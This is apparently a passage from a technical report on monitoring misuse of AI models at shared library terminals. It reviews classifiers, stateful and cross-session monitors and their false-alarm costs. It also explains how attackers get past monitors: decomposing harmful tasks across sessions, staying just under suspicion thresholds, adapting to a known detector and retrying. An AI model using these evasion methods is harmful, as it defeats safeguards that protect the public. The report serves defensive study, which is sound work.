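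Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, got far worse results with a monitor based on the 2025 idea. They ran 6,000 four-request attacks against six open-weight models on a local workstation, a set-up much like a library's own. The 2025 work doesn't say how to add up suspicion from one request to the next, so they supplied a rule from statistics called CUSUM. Each request *i* gets a number *ℓ*ᵢ, which is positive if it looks more like misuse than ordinary use and negative if it looks more ordinary. The monitor keeps a running total,

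*G*ᵢ = max(0, *G*ᵢ₋₁ + *ℓ*ᵢ),

and halts when *G* reaches a threshold. Suppose a suspicious request adds 1, a harmless one subtracts 0.5, and the threshold is 3. Three suspicious requests in a row end the conversation. But someone who follows each suspicious request with two harmless ones returns to zero every time and never reaches 3.

In the audit, the monitor raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful attack (12.1 per cent) and in 523 of the other 3,474, which the auditors counted as clean (15.1 per cent). The rate was slightly lower for successful attacks, probably because each request in the attacks looked so ordinary that the running total stayed near zero.

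This is a serious warning, but not a direct test of the 2025 monitor. The auditors used their own stopping rule, and in half of the runs the numbers came from a simple keyword scorer. "Clean" means only that the attack failed, so 15.1 per cent isn't the share of ordinary visitors the monitor would disturb.

In the same audit, DeepSeek-r1 refused all 100 harmful requests in a single-message test, but the four-request attacks succeeded against it 75.7 per cent of the time. They succeeded 34.9 per cent of the time against Qwen 3.6 and 5 per cent against OLMo-3.1. Qwen 3.6 and OLMo-3.1 are larger relatives of models that Kari Weaver recommends to academic libraries. A library that tests local models only with single questions could easily choose the wrong one.

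A newer approach sets the threshold from known attacks. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tracks a score through the conversation and ends the conversation when the score crosses a threshold. To guarantee that the monitor will stop 90 per cent of attacks in time, a developer with 60 known attacks must choose a threshold that stops at least 55 of them. The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the scores behave, as long as new attacks come from the same mix as the known ones. A monitor that ended every conversation immediately would also meet the guarantee, so the number of harmless conversations it ends matters just as much.

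When Zhang and colleagues let the monitor end 5 per cent of harmless conversations, 20 per cent of human-written attacks still succeeded against a model with its usual safety training, and 47 per cent succeeded against a model instructed to comply. Machine-written attacks were easier to stop, and 3 to 13 per cent of them succeeded.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that a simple calibrated threshold on a model's outputs performed about as well as more advanced sequential tests. The quality of the score may therefore matter more than the complexity of the statistics applied to it.

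Using more of a conversation's history can make a detector better or worse. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector that measures how a request would shift the model's internal parameters. On Llama 3.1, it separated attacks from real harmless chats best when it scored one message at a time, because earlier harmless messages diluted the signal. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) found that using the history cut a different detector's false positive rate from 51 to 22 per cent and slightly reduced the number of attacks it missed. A provider therefore has to test its own detector with and without the history.

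### False flags at the example library

Anthropic's figure of 0.05 per cent counts queries, so it applies to the example library's 10,000 daily exchanges:

10,000 × 0.0005 = 5 false flags a day.

The classifier would produce 500 false flags in the 100 days in which the library expects one session that seeks serious harm. Even if it caught every such session, only about one flagged session in 500 would be seeking serious harm. If each false flag falls on a different visitor, 0.5 per cent of sessions would be wrongly flagged.

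Other safeguards would disturb many more people. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, with deliberately broad classifiers for biology and cybersecurity that send flagged requests to a weaker model. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a news report, cites the company's early figure that over 95 per cent of sessions involved no such switch. It also shows basic questions about cancer triggering the switch. At the example library, a rate just under 5 per cent would affect almost 50 sessions a day.

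| Safeguard | Rate | Flags a day at the example library | In 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final Constitutional Classifiers++ system | 0.05% of exchanges | 5 | 500 |
| Original 2025 system | 0.38% of exchanges | 38 | 3,800 |
| Fable 5 at launch | Under 5% of sessions | Under 50 | Under 5,000 |
| Conf-Guard at the tested setting | 5% of sessions | 50 | 5,000 |
| Whole-conversation monitor in the 2026 benchmark | Up to 10% of sessions | Up to 100 | Up to 10,000 |

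All of these rates come from commercial services or laboratory tests, and a library's could differ a lot. During exams, for example, more visitors may ask about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless science questions more often than an ordinary classifier did. Thresholds can also transfer badly. Sheta and colleagues chose one using harmless conversations that a model had written, and it flagged more than 90 per cent of real ones. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), false alarms on about 1,000 ordinary chats ranged from none to 20 per cent, depending on the detector and its calibration.

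A library can estimate its rate of false flags itself. Almost all of its sessions are harmless, so nearly every flag is false. It could ask the provider or intermediary to run the classifier for a few weeks without acting on the results, and to report only the number of flags. At five flags a day, 20 days would give about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20 per cent. Nobody would need to keep the visitors' text. Measuring recall would still require staged attacks.

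### Responding without an account to punish

A classifier can lead to several responses within a session, and their costs to a harmless visitor differ:

| Response | What a harmless visitor loses | What an attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | One answer, and the time to reword the question | One attempt |
| Switch to a weaker model | Some quality, perhaps for the rest of the conversation | The stronger model's help |
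| Slow the session | Minutes of a short visit | Attempts per session |
| End the session | The conversation, any unsaved work and the remaining time | The same, until the next session |

Refusal is the simplest response, but an attacker can reword the request and try again. A harmless visitor may not know what to change, so someone asking whether two cleaning products are safe together could leave without an answer they need.

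Switching models gives that visitor an answer, but from a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, when a classifier flags a request, an Opus model answers it instead, a notice tells the user, and the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Anthropic blocks some requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses so that the user can edit the request or choose another model.

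How much users lose from the switch depends on how good the weaker model is. The difference may hardly matter for a school essay, but it can for specialised work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent evaluators who could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts and sent others to a weaker model. The safeguard also works only if the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help.

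Broad classifiers can improve with use. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and accepted many false positives because a single case of misuse could be catastrophic. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier and cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now get through more often. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

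Attackers can learn from a visible switch what set off the classifier. Anthropic at first hid its Fable 5 safeguards for requests about developing advanced language models. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, and that hidden ones can be narrower. It then made the safeguards visible and called its first choice "the wrong tradeoff". At a library, a hidden switch would leave visitors relying on a poorer answer without knowing it, so showing the switch is better even though it gives attackers some information.

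Anthropic checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory from earlier conversations. If memory is switched on when a session passes from one visitor to the next, the first visitor's questions could trigger a block for the second. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At a shared terminal, that charge would fall on whoever pays for the subscription, not on the visitor who caused it.

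The delay used to slow a session would be easy to adjust. It could start at one minute and double with each further flag. A visitor with one false flag would lose a minute, while a visitor with five flags would lose 31 minutes in total, longer than an average session at the example library.

Ending the session is the harshest response, so it makes sense to require more than one flag. If false flags were independent, about one harmless ten-exchange session in 90,000 would get two or more, or roughly one every 100 days at the example library. If each of a person's requests had an even chance of being flagged, nearly 99 per cent of their ten-exchange sessions would get at least two flags.

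The real number of harmless visitors affected would be higher, because someone who sets off the classifier once often asks a related question next. If one in ten of the 500 falsely flagged visitors got a second flag this way, the library would still end only about 50 harmless sessions in those 100 days. But as with the five-flag rule, a careful attacker could avoid the penalty by stopping one flag short of the limit in each session.

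## Detecting misuse across sessions that carry no name

A visitor who splits a harmful task into parts may not need to worry about reaching a limit on flags, because each part can look too harmless to be flagged.

As a harmless example, suppose a school sets up a model to help with homework but not to write essays. On Monday a student asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. On Wednesday, at a different terminal, the student asks how a good essay moves from one argument to the next. On Friday the student pastes in some rough paragraphs and asks for smoother wording. Thousands of people send requests like these. The model answers all three, and the student now has most of an essay.

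A session classifier given the full text of Friday's conversation detects only a request for better wording. The evidence of rule-breaking is that one person received all three answers, which no single session shows. To detect this, a stateful monitor must keep data from earlier sessions after the terminal resets.

Harmful tasks can be split in much the same way. Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark on a collection of tasks in which each harmful goal was split into three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. A visitor to the example library could send seven requests in one session, or one a day for a week.

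### How much splitting a task helps

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured the effect by changing only how they delivered the same requests. They tested nine models on two tasks, making a phishing kit (a fake login page and an email that leads to it) and making an improvised firebomb. An attempt counted as a success if it earned at least half the points on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7 per cent when they put all the parts into one message, 26 per cent when they sent the parts one by one in the same conversation, and 37.4 per cent when they sent each part to a fresh session.

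Splitting made little difference to some models, including GPT-5.4. An expert had also worked out the parts in advance, which a novice might be unable to do.

A determined attacker may already have a weaker model with no safeguards, so the extra help from the guarded model matters more than its raw score. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, call this extra help uplift and define it as

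Δ = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak),

where *r*(attack) is the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes with the guarded model's help and *r*(weak) is the share that the weak model completes alone. To measure it, they needed questions that a weak model usually gets wrong, a safety-trained model refuses, and several strong models without those safeguards all answer in the same way. Of 4,800 generated candidates, only 50 biology questions passed every filter.

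GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3 per cent of these questions when asked directly. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7 per cent, and decomposition raised it to 50.6 per cent. The questions were multiple-choice, so part of that score comes from guessing. Against models that refused less often, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary jailbreaks worked slightly better than decomposition. Decomposition therefore seems most useful against models that refuse most often.

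### Detectors that keep a record of each user

The 2025 benchmark also tests defences by having a detector pick out the harmful users among simulated users who have each sent between 10 and 400 requests. A harmless user's requests all come from biology questions that models normally answer. A harmful user mixes in parts of dangerous questions, and the researchers vary how many.

Brown and colleagues first tried judging each request alone. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a widely used filtering model, scored 0.60 on decomposed requests and 0.76 after extra training on examples of the attack.

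Adding a memory improved the detector. For each user, it kept the 30 most suspicious requests and showed them together to a language model, which judged the user as a whole. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller trained filter, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a memory seems to need a capable model to interpret it. A simpler memory of the latest requests failed when ordinary requests pushed out older, suspicious ones. Even the memory of the most suspicious requests led to many more false alarms when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's history.

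Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps a list of what the user has obtained. Experts first break each type of attack into the components it requires. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's answers and marks which components they contain, with a 1 for present and a 0 for absent. Magnet then combines the marks from all the user's sessions:

*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ.

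Once a component is marked 1, it stays 1, however many harmless sessions follow. Magnet flags the user when the components marked 1 cover a chosen fraction of any attack. In the essay example, the components might be the facts, the structure and the polished text, and the student would complete the list on Friday.

In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet had a recall of 75.0 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for a detector that judged each session separately. A third detector, which kept only the 20 most suspicious messages, reached 72.0 per cent. Most of the gain therefore comes from having any memory across sessions, and the component list adds a little. The published scores imply that Magnet's precision (the share of its flags that were right) was about 95 per cent. If half the scenarios were harmless, its false positive rate was 3 to 4 per cent, which is far too high for a library where almost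 everyone is harmless. Magnet can recognise only attacks whose components an expert has already listed.

Magnet needs a stable user ID, and its test assumes that attackers don't spread their work over several accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens and network addresses as links that are harder to change. But at a shared terminal without personal accounts, none of these stays with a visitor from one session to the next.

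Other tests of detection across sessions also depend on some form of identity. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents a benchmark that ties each of its 26 attack patterns to an "identity anchor", which determines whose actions count towards a violation. A terminal that wipes each session has no such anchor for its visitors.

### Matching requests without any identity

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes the worst case for the provider, in which everyone's requests arrive in one mixed stream without accounts, session IDs or network addresses. The detector therefore has only the text to work with.

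The TwinGate detector uses two encoders, small models that turn a text into a vector, or list of numbers. Texts that an encoder treats as similar get vectors that are close together. The first encoder is an off-the-shelf model that captures what a request says. The researchers trained the second to capture which harmful goal a request might serve. They gave it groups of requests made by splitting up a single harmful goal, along with the goal itself, and adjusted it until each group's vectors were close together and far from those of harmless requests.

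Including the complete goal made a large difference. Two parts of a plan may be related only through the plan, such as a question about the causes of the French Revolution and a request for smoother wording. The goal gives both parts a shared target to move towards during training.

When a new request arrives, TwinGate works in this order:

1. It compares the request's first vector with those of all stored requests. If one is nearly identical, TwinGate repeats the decision it made then.
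2. Otherwise, it compares the second vector, *z*, with the stored ones. It blocks the request if the closest match exceeds a threshold, max(*z* · *z*ⱼ) > *τ*, and allows it if not.
3. It stores both vectors and the decision for future comparisons.

The first step keeps TwinGate from blocking a common question just because many people ask it. But it also repeats mistakes, so if TwinGate wrongly blocks a question about mixing cleaning products, it blocks the next visitor who asks almost the same question.

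TwinGate had a recall above 76 per cent on harmful goals that were not in its training data, with a false positive rate below 0.2 per cent. A goal counted as caught if the detector blocked at least one of its parts. In a smaller test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker usually got one or two answers first. That is enough for someone who needs only one answer, though it may not matter if the task needs seven. When Sun and colleagues required three matching requests before a block, recall fell from 77 to 51 per cent.

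An automated attacker succeeded about 99 per cent of the time with no defence and 9 per cent of the time against TwinGate. When the attacker had access to the detector's full design and adapted its requests, it succeeded 18 per cent of the time. These are strong results for a detector that has no information about who sent a request, although models generated the split tasks and the ordinary requests came from public datasets.

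At the example library, a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent would mean up to 20 wrongly blocked requests a day, compared with up to 5 at the best exchange classifier system's rate of 0.05 per cent.

Memory could also be a constraint. A graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory can hold one set of vectors for about 6 million requests. The example library would take 600 days to fill it, but a provider that receives 1,000 requests a second would fill it in 100 minutes. To compare Friday's requests with Monday's, that provider would have to store about 346 million requests, which would take almost 60 such processors for each of the two sets of vectors. A large provider could afford this. Merging similar old requests would reduce the memory needed, and TwinGate worked nearly as well with room for only a quarter of the traffic. Sun and colleagues also object to indefinite storage on privacy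 grounds, and libraries are likely to object too.

### Clustering sessions and judging the groups

A vector match is quick to compute but gives only a number. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses similar matches to choose which conversations a language model should examine together. Davis Brown led both this study and the 2025 benchmark.

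The monitor first scores each new request, with its conversation so far, for signs of misuse. It then computes a vector for the request and assigns the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Comparing a request with a few cluster centres takes much less work than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The monitor keeps the most suspicious conversations in each cluster. When a request scores high, or when enough moderate evidence builds up in its cluster, a second language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

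The researchers tested the monitor on cyberattacks in which each conversation covered only a small, innocent-looking part of the task. An ordinary monitor caught these attacks about a fifth as often as earlier kinds. They hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations and compared the two monitors:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
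|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cluster monitor also caught attacks about 30 per cent earlier. Among the slowest detections (the 99th percentile), it caught the attack after 25.4 harmful steps instead of 37.2. It added almost no delay for about 99 per cent of requests, because only the rest had to wait for the second model.

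Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. The published figures show this only faintly, since the gap at 100 to 1 is still almost 11 percentage points. They show more clearly that the cluster monitor has to refuse more harmless requests to catch a similar share of attacks. At 100 to 1, it catches about 85 per cent of attacks and refuses something in 4.30 per cent of harmless conversations, compared with about 2.4 to 3.1 per cent for similar recall at 10 to 1.

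The example library has about 100,000 harmless sessions for each harmful one, a ratio a thousand times higher than in the harder test. Even if the false positive rate stayed at 1.47 per cent, the monitor would refuse something in about 15 harmless sessions a day. It would also have few harmful sessions to cluster. If there is one every hundred days, a second session from the same attack may never come, or may come after the monitor has deleted the first. A provider that pooled a thousand such libraries would receive about ten harmful sessions a day, but they might be unrelated.

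The monitor can work without users' identities, as long as it can tell where each session begins and ends. A random session ID, like the one OpenAI accepts for users who haven't logged in, would be enough. However, the second model is instructed to treat similar suspicious steps in separate sessions as strong evidence of an organised attack. At a library, those sessions could come from 20 students doing the same computer security exercise.

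Six testers attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked, using 1,159 user IDs. It detected attempts to mislead the second model in 82 per cent of 644 sessions. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks it was not designed for, because people tend to reuse a trick with small changes, even after switching to a new ID. This is encouraging for shared terminals, where a visitor may bring the same jailbreak to several sessions. The testers also exposed weaknesses that led to design changes, and Brown and colleagues say that someone who works hard to disguise the parts can still partly succeed.

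### Ordinary users can look coordinated

Two studies from late 2026 give reasons to expect less from these detectors in practice. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines a different kind of misuse, in which a company spreads questions over many accounts to collect training data for a copy of the model. The detection problem is similar, because each account looks ordinary and the provider may have only the text to connect them.

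Khilar's main finding is that ordinary users limit which misuse campaigns a detector can find. Ordinary users follow the news, copy the same templates and work on the same homework, so their sessions form groups too. A campaign stands out only if its sessions look more coordinated than those of the most coordinated group of innocent users that week.

A short calculation shows how strict this limit can be. Suppose a harmless group whose requests look exactly like a campaign's appears in a share *π* of weeks. If the detector catches the campaign with probability *d*, it must also flag the harmless group with probability *d*. This alone produces false alarms in a share *πd* of weeks. To keep the false alarm rate at or below *α*, the detector must satisfy

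*d* ≤ *α*/*π*.

If a group of harmless sessions that looks identical to a misuse campaign appears in one week out of five, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks, the detector can catch at most 5 per cent of such campaigns. This limit applies only when the two look identical, and many attacks differ from ordinary use in some way. But a library near a school could produce close matches every term.

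Khilar kept aside 17 weeks of real chat logs for a final test. On these logs, the detectors caught simple campaigns that controlled at least 14 per cent of the accounts in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. When the campaign's share was 2.5 per cent or less, no detector in the study had both a usable false alarm rate and a useful chance of detection. In the example library, five visits by one person would be 0.07 per cent of the 7,000 weekly sessions. The comparison is loose, because Khilar counts accounts and looks for a different kind of misuse, but the gap is very large.

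The detectors also couldn't identify why a group was coordinated. In one experiment, harmless users testing a model on a set of maths problems set off an alarm in about 80 per cent of weeks.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested their own version of the cluster monitor against programs that search for a jailbreak by trying thousands of variations. The monitor cut the success rate of one existing program from 77 per cent to zero and of another from 80 to 9 per cent. When the researchers adapted the programs to the defence, success rates rose to as high as 100 per cent.

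A clustering defence has to group an attacker's requests, judge the group correctly and avoid blocking harmless people whose requests land in the same group. The adapted attacks made it fail at all three. Even without an attack, the defence blocked 3.5 per cent of harmless requests, against 0.35 per cent for a classifier with no memory. At the example library, these rates would mean 350 wrongly blocked requests a day instead of 35. An attacker who controlled only 0.1 per cent of the traffic could add about five percentage points to the clustering defence's rate of wrongly blocked requests.

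Few people could run such a search at a public terminal, because even the smaller search budget in the study, 9,600 requests, would take 960 sessions of ten exchanges. A visitor could still bring a jailbreak found elsewhere. Sabolić and colleagues also used general-purpose models with written instructions, and classifiers trained for the task might do better. The study provides little evidence about decomposition, but it shows that a detector's success against existing attacks poorly predicts how well it will do once attackers know about it.

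Bowen Sun, who led the TwinGate study, later found serious limits in adapted versions of both TwinGate and the cluster monitor. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that some of these limits apply to any detector with the same information.

### Who could run such a detector

All of these detectors need to receive the text and keep something from it after the session ends. This rules out most of the organisations around a shared terminal:

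| Organisation | What it receives | Can it compare sessions? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Every request and answer | Yes, if it keeps the text or vectors made from it |
| Provider that keeps nothing after answering | Every request and answer, briefly | No |
| Intermediary that runs the chat interface | Every request and answer | Only if it stores the text or vectors |
| Intermediary that only hands over logged-in sessions | Session details, possibly browsing activity | Not by content, unless it also collects and stores the text |
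| Venue that uses a hosted model | Encrypted traffic | No |
| Venue that runs a local model | Every request and answer | Yes, for its own sessions, if it stops deleting everything |

The provider is in the best position to link sessions because it receives requests from many venues and from ordinary accounts. It could match a library session with something the same person tried at home. Providers already do some of this when they have accounts to examine. Brown and colleagues report that Anthropic uncovered a hacking campaign against about 30 targets in 2025 by combining evidence from separate sessions.

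Each provider sees only the requests made to its own service, so a visitor to a workstation like Public AI's could ask a chatbot for one part of a task and Replit for another. An intermediary that stores no conversations couldn't put the parts together either. Isak and Dressman expect attacks to succeed more often when the attacker sends each part to the model least likely to refuse it, but they did not test this.

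A library with a local model has a technical advantage because it controls every log and has little traffic to search. TwinGate's measured memory would hold more than a year of the example library's requests. But the library would have to keep a record of what visitors asked, which it runs the model locally to avoid. The library would also miss anything a visitor did at another branch or on another service.

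Keeping vectors instead of text reduces the exposure but doesn't make the record anonymous. Vectors are useful for detection because they preserve much of a request's meaning, so a vector from a question about a rare disease still reveals something about the visitor. The cluster monitor also keeps excerpts of suspicious conversations for the second model to read. With a false positive rate of a few per cent, most of the stored excerpts at a library would come from innocent people.

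A provider could limit the harm by deleting records sooner, but it would then detect less. If it deletes everything after 24 hours, it will never link the visits of someone who returns every second day. Keeping records for 30 days would cover most of the patterns in the essay example, but the provider would then hold vectors or text from about 30,000 sessions at the example library.

### What a terminal or venue label would add

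The provider could also ask for a label identifying each session's venue. It usually receives the building's network address already, so the label would mainly add that the address belongs to a library. This would help the provider interpret activity from that address. In Khilar's data, for example, each network address counts as one account, so a whole library would look like one very active person with unusually varied interests.

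A venue label would also narrow the search for related sessions. Someone who always uses the same library would be one of about 1,000 visitors a day instead of one of millions of users. But the share of harmful sessions would still be tiny, as the figure of 0.07 per cent shows, and the person could switch libraries.

A terminal label would rarely link a person's visits. If someone makes five visits and is given one of the 50 terminals at random each time, the chance that at least two of the visits share a terminal is about 19 per cent. Visitors with a favourite seat would be easier to link, but someone who wants to avoid detection can change seats.

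The label could also do harm if a detector treated the terminal as a user. Suppose Magnet kept one list for each terminal and tracked an attack with five components, and each component appeared by chance in 1 per cent of harmless sessions. Each terminal has about 20 sessions a day. If the components appeared independently, the chance that a terminal's list would be complete after *n* sessions is

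(1 − 0.99ⁿ)⁵.

After five days, about 10 per cent of the terminals would have a complete list. After 15 days, 78 per cent would, although no visitor had done anything wrong.

Labels are more useful when combined with other evidence. When Khilar gave a detector 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, it found 96 to 100 per cent of the whole group, although the test used ideal thresholds and assumed that the provider knew the group's size. At a library, the provider could start with two sessions that staff knew came from the same person and look for similar sessions nearby, instead of searching all its traffic for an unknown pattern. But staff would have to notice the person and remember the times, and somebody would have to tell the provider.

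The same precision makes visitors easier to identify. On an average day, about 1,000 people use the example library and 20 use any one terminal, but only one person is at that terminal at 2.15 on a Tuesday afternoon. The provider wouldn't know that person's name, but the library might, from a booking record, a printed pass or a camera. Anyone who obtained both sets of records could match the name with the conversation. In a branch with five visitors a day, a member of staff might be able to guess who it was from just the venue label and the time.

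A random session ID lets the cluster monitor separate one visitor's requests from the next visitor's without revealing the seat or the building, although the network address still does. A venue could add a general label such as "public library" without naming itself. A terminal label would need a much stronger reason. If it changed every night, it could not connect a person's Monday and Friday sessions. A label that lasted all week could connect them only if the person used the same terminal, and it would also create a week-long record of everyone else's sessions there.

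## The limit on detection when sessions cannot be linked

Better engineering could fix some weaknesses of detectors that compare unlinked sessions, such as small memories and poor judges. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues consider an ideal detector without these weaknesses. It keeps every request, has unlimited computing power and identifies exactly which part of a harmful task each request could serve, but it cannot determine who will combine the answers. They prove that this alone limits how many attacks the detector can stop without turning away harmless users.

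### Grouping requests and pooling answers

A service can group requests that share an account, a session ID or some other visible link. Sun and colleagues call requests grouped this way a *linkable group*. They call whoever can bring a set of answers together an *access coalition*, which may be one person or several people who share what they receive.

At a shared terminal, the sessions that a detector groups together often don't match the set of answers one person has collected. If a visitor returns without logging in, the detector puts their visits in separate groups, even though the visitor can combine the answers from all of them. When an account is passed between people, the detector groups all their sessions together, even though each person may have seen only some of the answers.

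The student who collects an essay in parts on Monday, Wednesday and Friday sends three requests that could also have come from three students with one honest question each. The words, times, terminals and session IDs could all be identical. A detector that has only this record must make the same decisions in both cases, so it either lets the cheating student through or blocks someone who did nothing wrong.

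A more capable language model wouldn't solve this. Vectors, suspicion scores, summaries and the model's draft answers all come from the record, which is the same in both cases, so they are the same as well. The detector needs evidence from outside the record, such as proof that two sessions belong to one person or a trustworthy log of what someone did with the answers.

People leave traces in what they write and when they visit, and the ideal detector may use them. The limits below apply when those traces don't distinguish the attacker's request from harmless requests for the same part. An attacker can make the traces less distinctive by having a model reword each request.

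### The limit with one attempt

Suppose that 40 other students ask about the causes of the French Revolution, 20 ask how to structure an essay and 60 ask for smoother wording. The detector can stop the cheat by blocking any one of the three parts. Always blocking structure turns away the fewest harmless students, 20. If the detector tosses a coin and blocks structure only on heads, it stops the cheat half the time and turns away ten harmless students on average.

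For an attacker who follows a fixed plan and tries for each part once, Sun and colleagues prove that no detector can do better than

attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

Here *B* is the average number of harmless requests the detector may block. Each harmful task has a part that the fewest harmless users ask for, and *D* is the total number of harmless requests for those parts across all the tasks. With *D* = 20 and *B* = 5, the cheat succeeds 75 per cent of the time.

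When there are several harmful tasks, the best detector uses one coin toss for all of them. A separate toss for each task would give an attacker who tries every task a better chance of completing at least one.

### Why recognisable users help

The limit is less strict when harmless users are recognisable. If a programming class uses one account all term, a detector can learn to allow the class's requests and block the same requests from a newcomer. Sun and colleagues study a rule that picks one part of each harmful task and blocks any new group's first request for that part.

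In the most favourable grouping tested, all the harmless requests for a part came from one long-standing group. To stop every fixed one-attempt attack, the rule then had to block only one harmless request per task, or 91 of 11,393 (0.80 per cent). In the least favourable grouping, every harmless user arrived as a newcomer, like the attacker, and stopping every attack meant blocking 1,998 harmless requests (17.54 per cent).

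A terminal without logins produces the least favourable grouping, because the reset makes every visitor appear new. Labelling the terminal doesn't fix this, because an attacker at a library terminal in use for months would look as familiar as everyone else who uses it, and a rule against newcomers would never block the attack.

### What retries change

A blocked attacker can try again, but so can a blocked harmless user. Suppose everyone tries for a part up to *R* times. Write *d* for the share of harmless users the detector must turn away to stop every task, and suppose it does so with probability *x*. For every harmless user who arrives, it blocks *Rdx* requests on average. The blocked users send extra requests, so the average number sent per user is 1 + (*R* − 1)*dx*. The share of harmless requests that the detector blocks is therefore

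*β* = *Rdx* / (1 + (*R* − 1)*dx*).

Solving for *x* and subtracting it from 1 gives the lowest attack success rate that any detector can reach:

attack success = max(0, 1 − *β* / (*d*(*R* − (*R* − 1)*β*))).

As an example, take *d* = 0.0506 and let the detector block 1 per cent of harmless requests, so *β* = 0.01. With one attempt, the attacker succeeds 1 − 0.01/0.0506, or about 80 per cent, of the time. Two attempts raise this to 90 per cent and sixteen to 98.75 per cent. The results for one and sixteen attempts match the medians that Sun and colleagues found across 800 randomly generated groupings. The same formula gives these results for the two extremes:

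| How harmless users appear to the service | *d* | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In long-standing groups | 0.0080 | 0% | 37% | 92% |
| Median random grouping | 0.0506 | 80% | 90% | 98.75% |
| All as newcomers | 0.1754 | 94% | 97% | 99.6% |

The rise from left to right depends partly on how the formula counts harm to users. A harmless user who gets sixteen refusals uses up sixteen times as much of the budget as a user who gets one. If *f* is instead the share of harmless users who never get their answer, the limit becomes

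attack success = max(0, 1 − *f*/*d*),

and the number of attempts no longer matters. A library that accepted losing 1 per cent of these users could, in the median grouping, hold attack success at 80 per cent however often people retried. But its detector would have to recognise and refuse every rewording of the same request, even from a new session.

If a detector is less consistent, each new attempt gives the attacker another chance. If the attacker's best wording gets a part through with probability *r*, and attempts are independent, the chance of getting that part through within *R* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴿ. For a task with three parts and *r* = 0.3, the chance of getting all three through rises from 2.7 per cent with one attempt per part to 58 per cent with five and 99 per cent with sixteen.

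The attacker also learns from each refusal which wordings and identities work, while the provider learns little because it can't tell whether it blocked an attacker or a harmless user. In simulations, an attacker who used Thompson sampling, a standard trial-and-error method, reached a 99.4 per cent success rate, compared with 47.2 per cent for one who never changed approach. The method's only input was whether the detector had allowed or blocked each request.

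### Ten policies on matched requests

To test real detectors, Sun and colleagues generated 500 programming tasks with harmful cybersecurity goals and ran them only in an isolated test environment. They used nine tasks to develop the method. They kept each of the other 491 only if two commercial models refused it outright and a local model without safeguards couldn't complete it alone. The local model then had to split the task into parts that a commercial service would answer one at a time. Each answer had to pass automatic tests, and the assembled program had to work. The final set contained 262 tasks.

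The researchers then used models to write harmless requests for the same parts, and kept those whose answers passed the same tests. The main collection has 91 tasks, 365 parts and 11,393 matched harmless requests, with at least ten for every part. Earlier evaluations mostly hid attacks among unrelated traffic, so a detector could do well just by recognising the topic.

In each run, the researchers chose which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, rotating that role evenly among them. Without this rotation, a simple detector of word patterns could have separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, because every generated harmless request began with the same 162 characters. When the researchers deleted that opening, the detector did no better than chance.

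A policy could block at most 1 per cent of the matched harmless requests and 0.5 per cent of ordinary requests. The researchers set each detector's threshold on separate tasks, then tested it on tasks similar to its training examples and on 11 families of tasks that no detector had encountered. These are the one-attempt results:

| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Matched requests blocked | Attack success, unseen tasks | Matched requests blocked |
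|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
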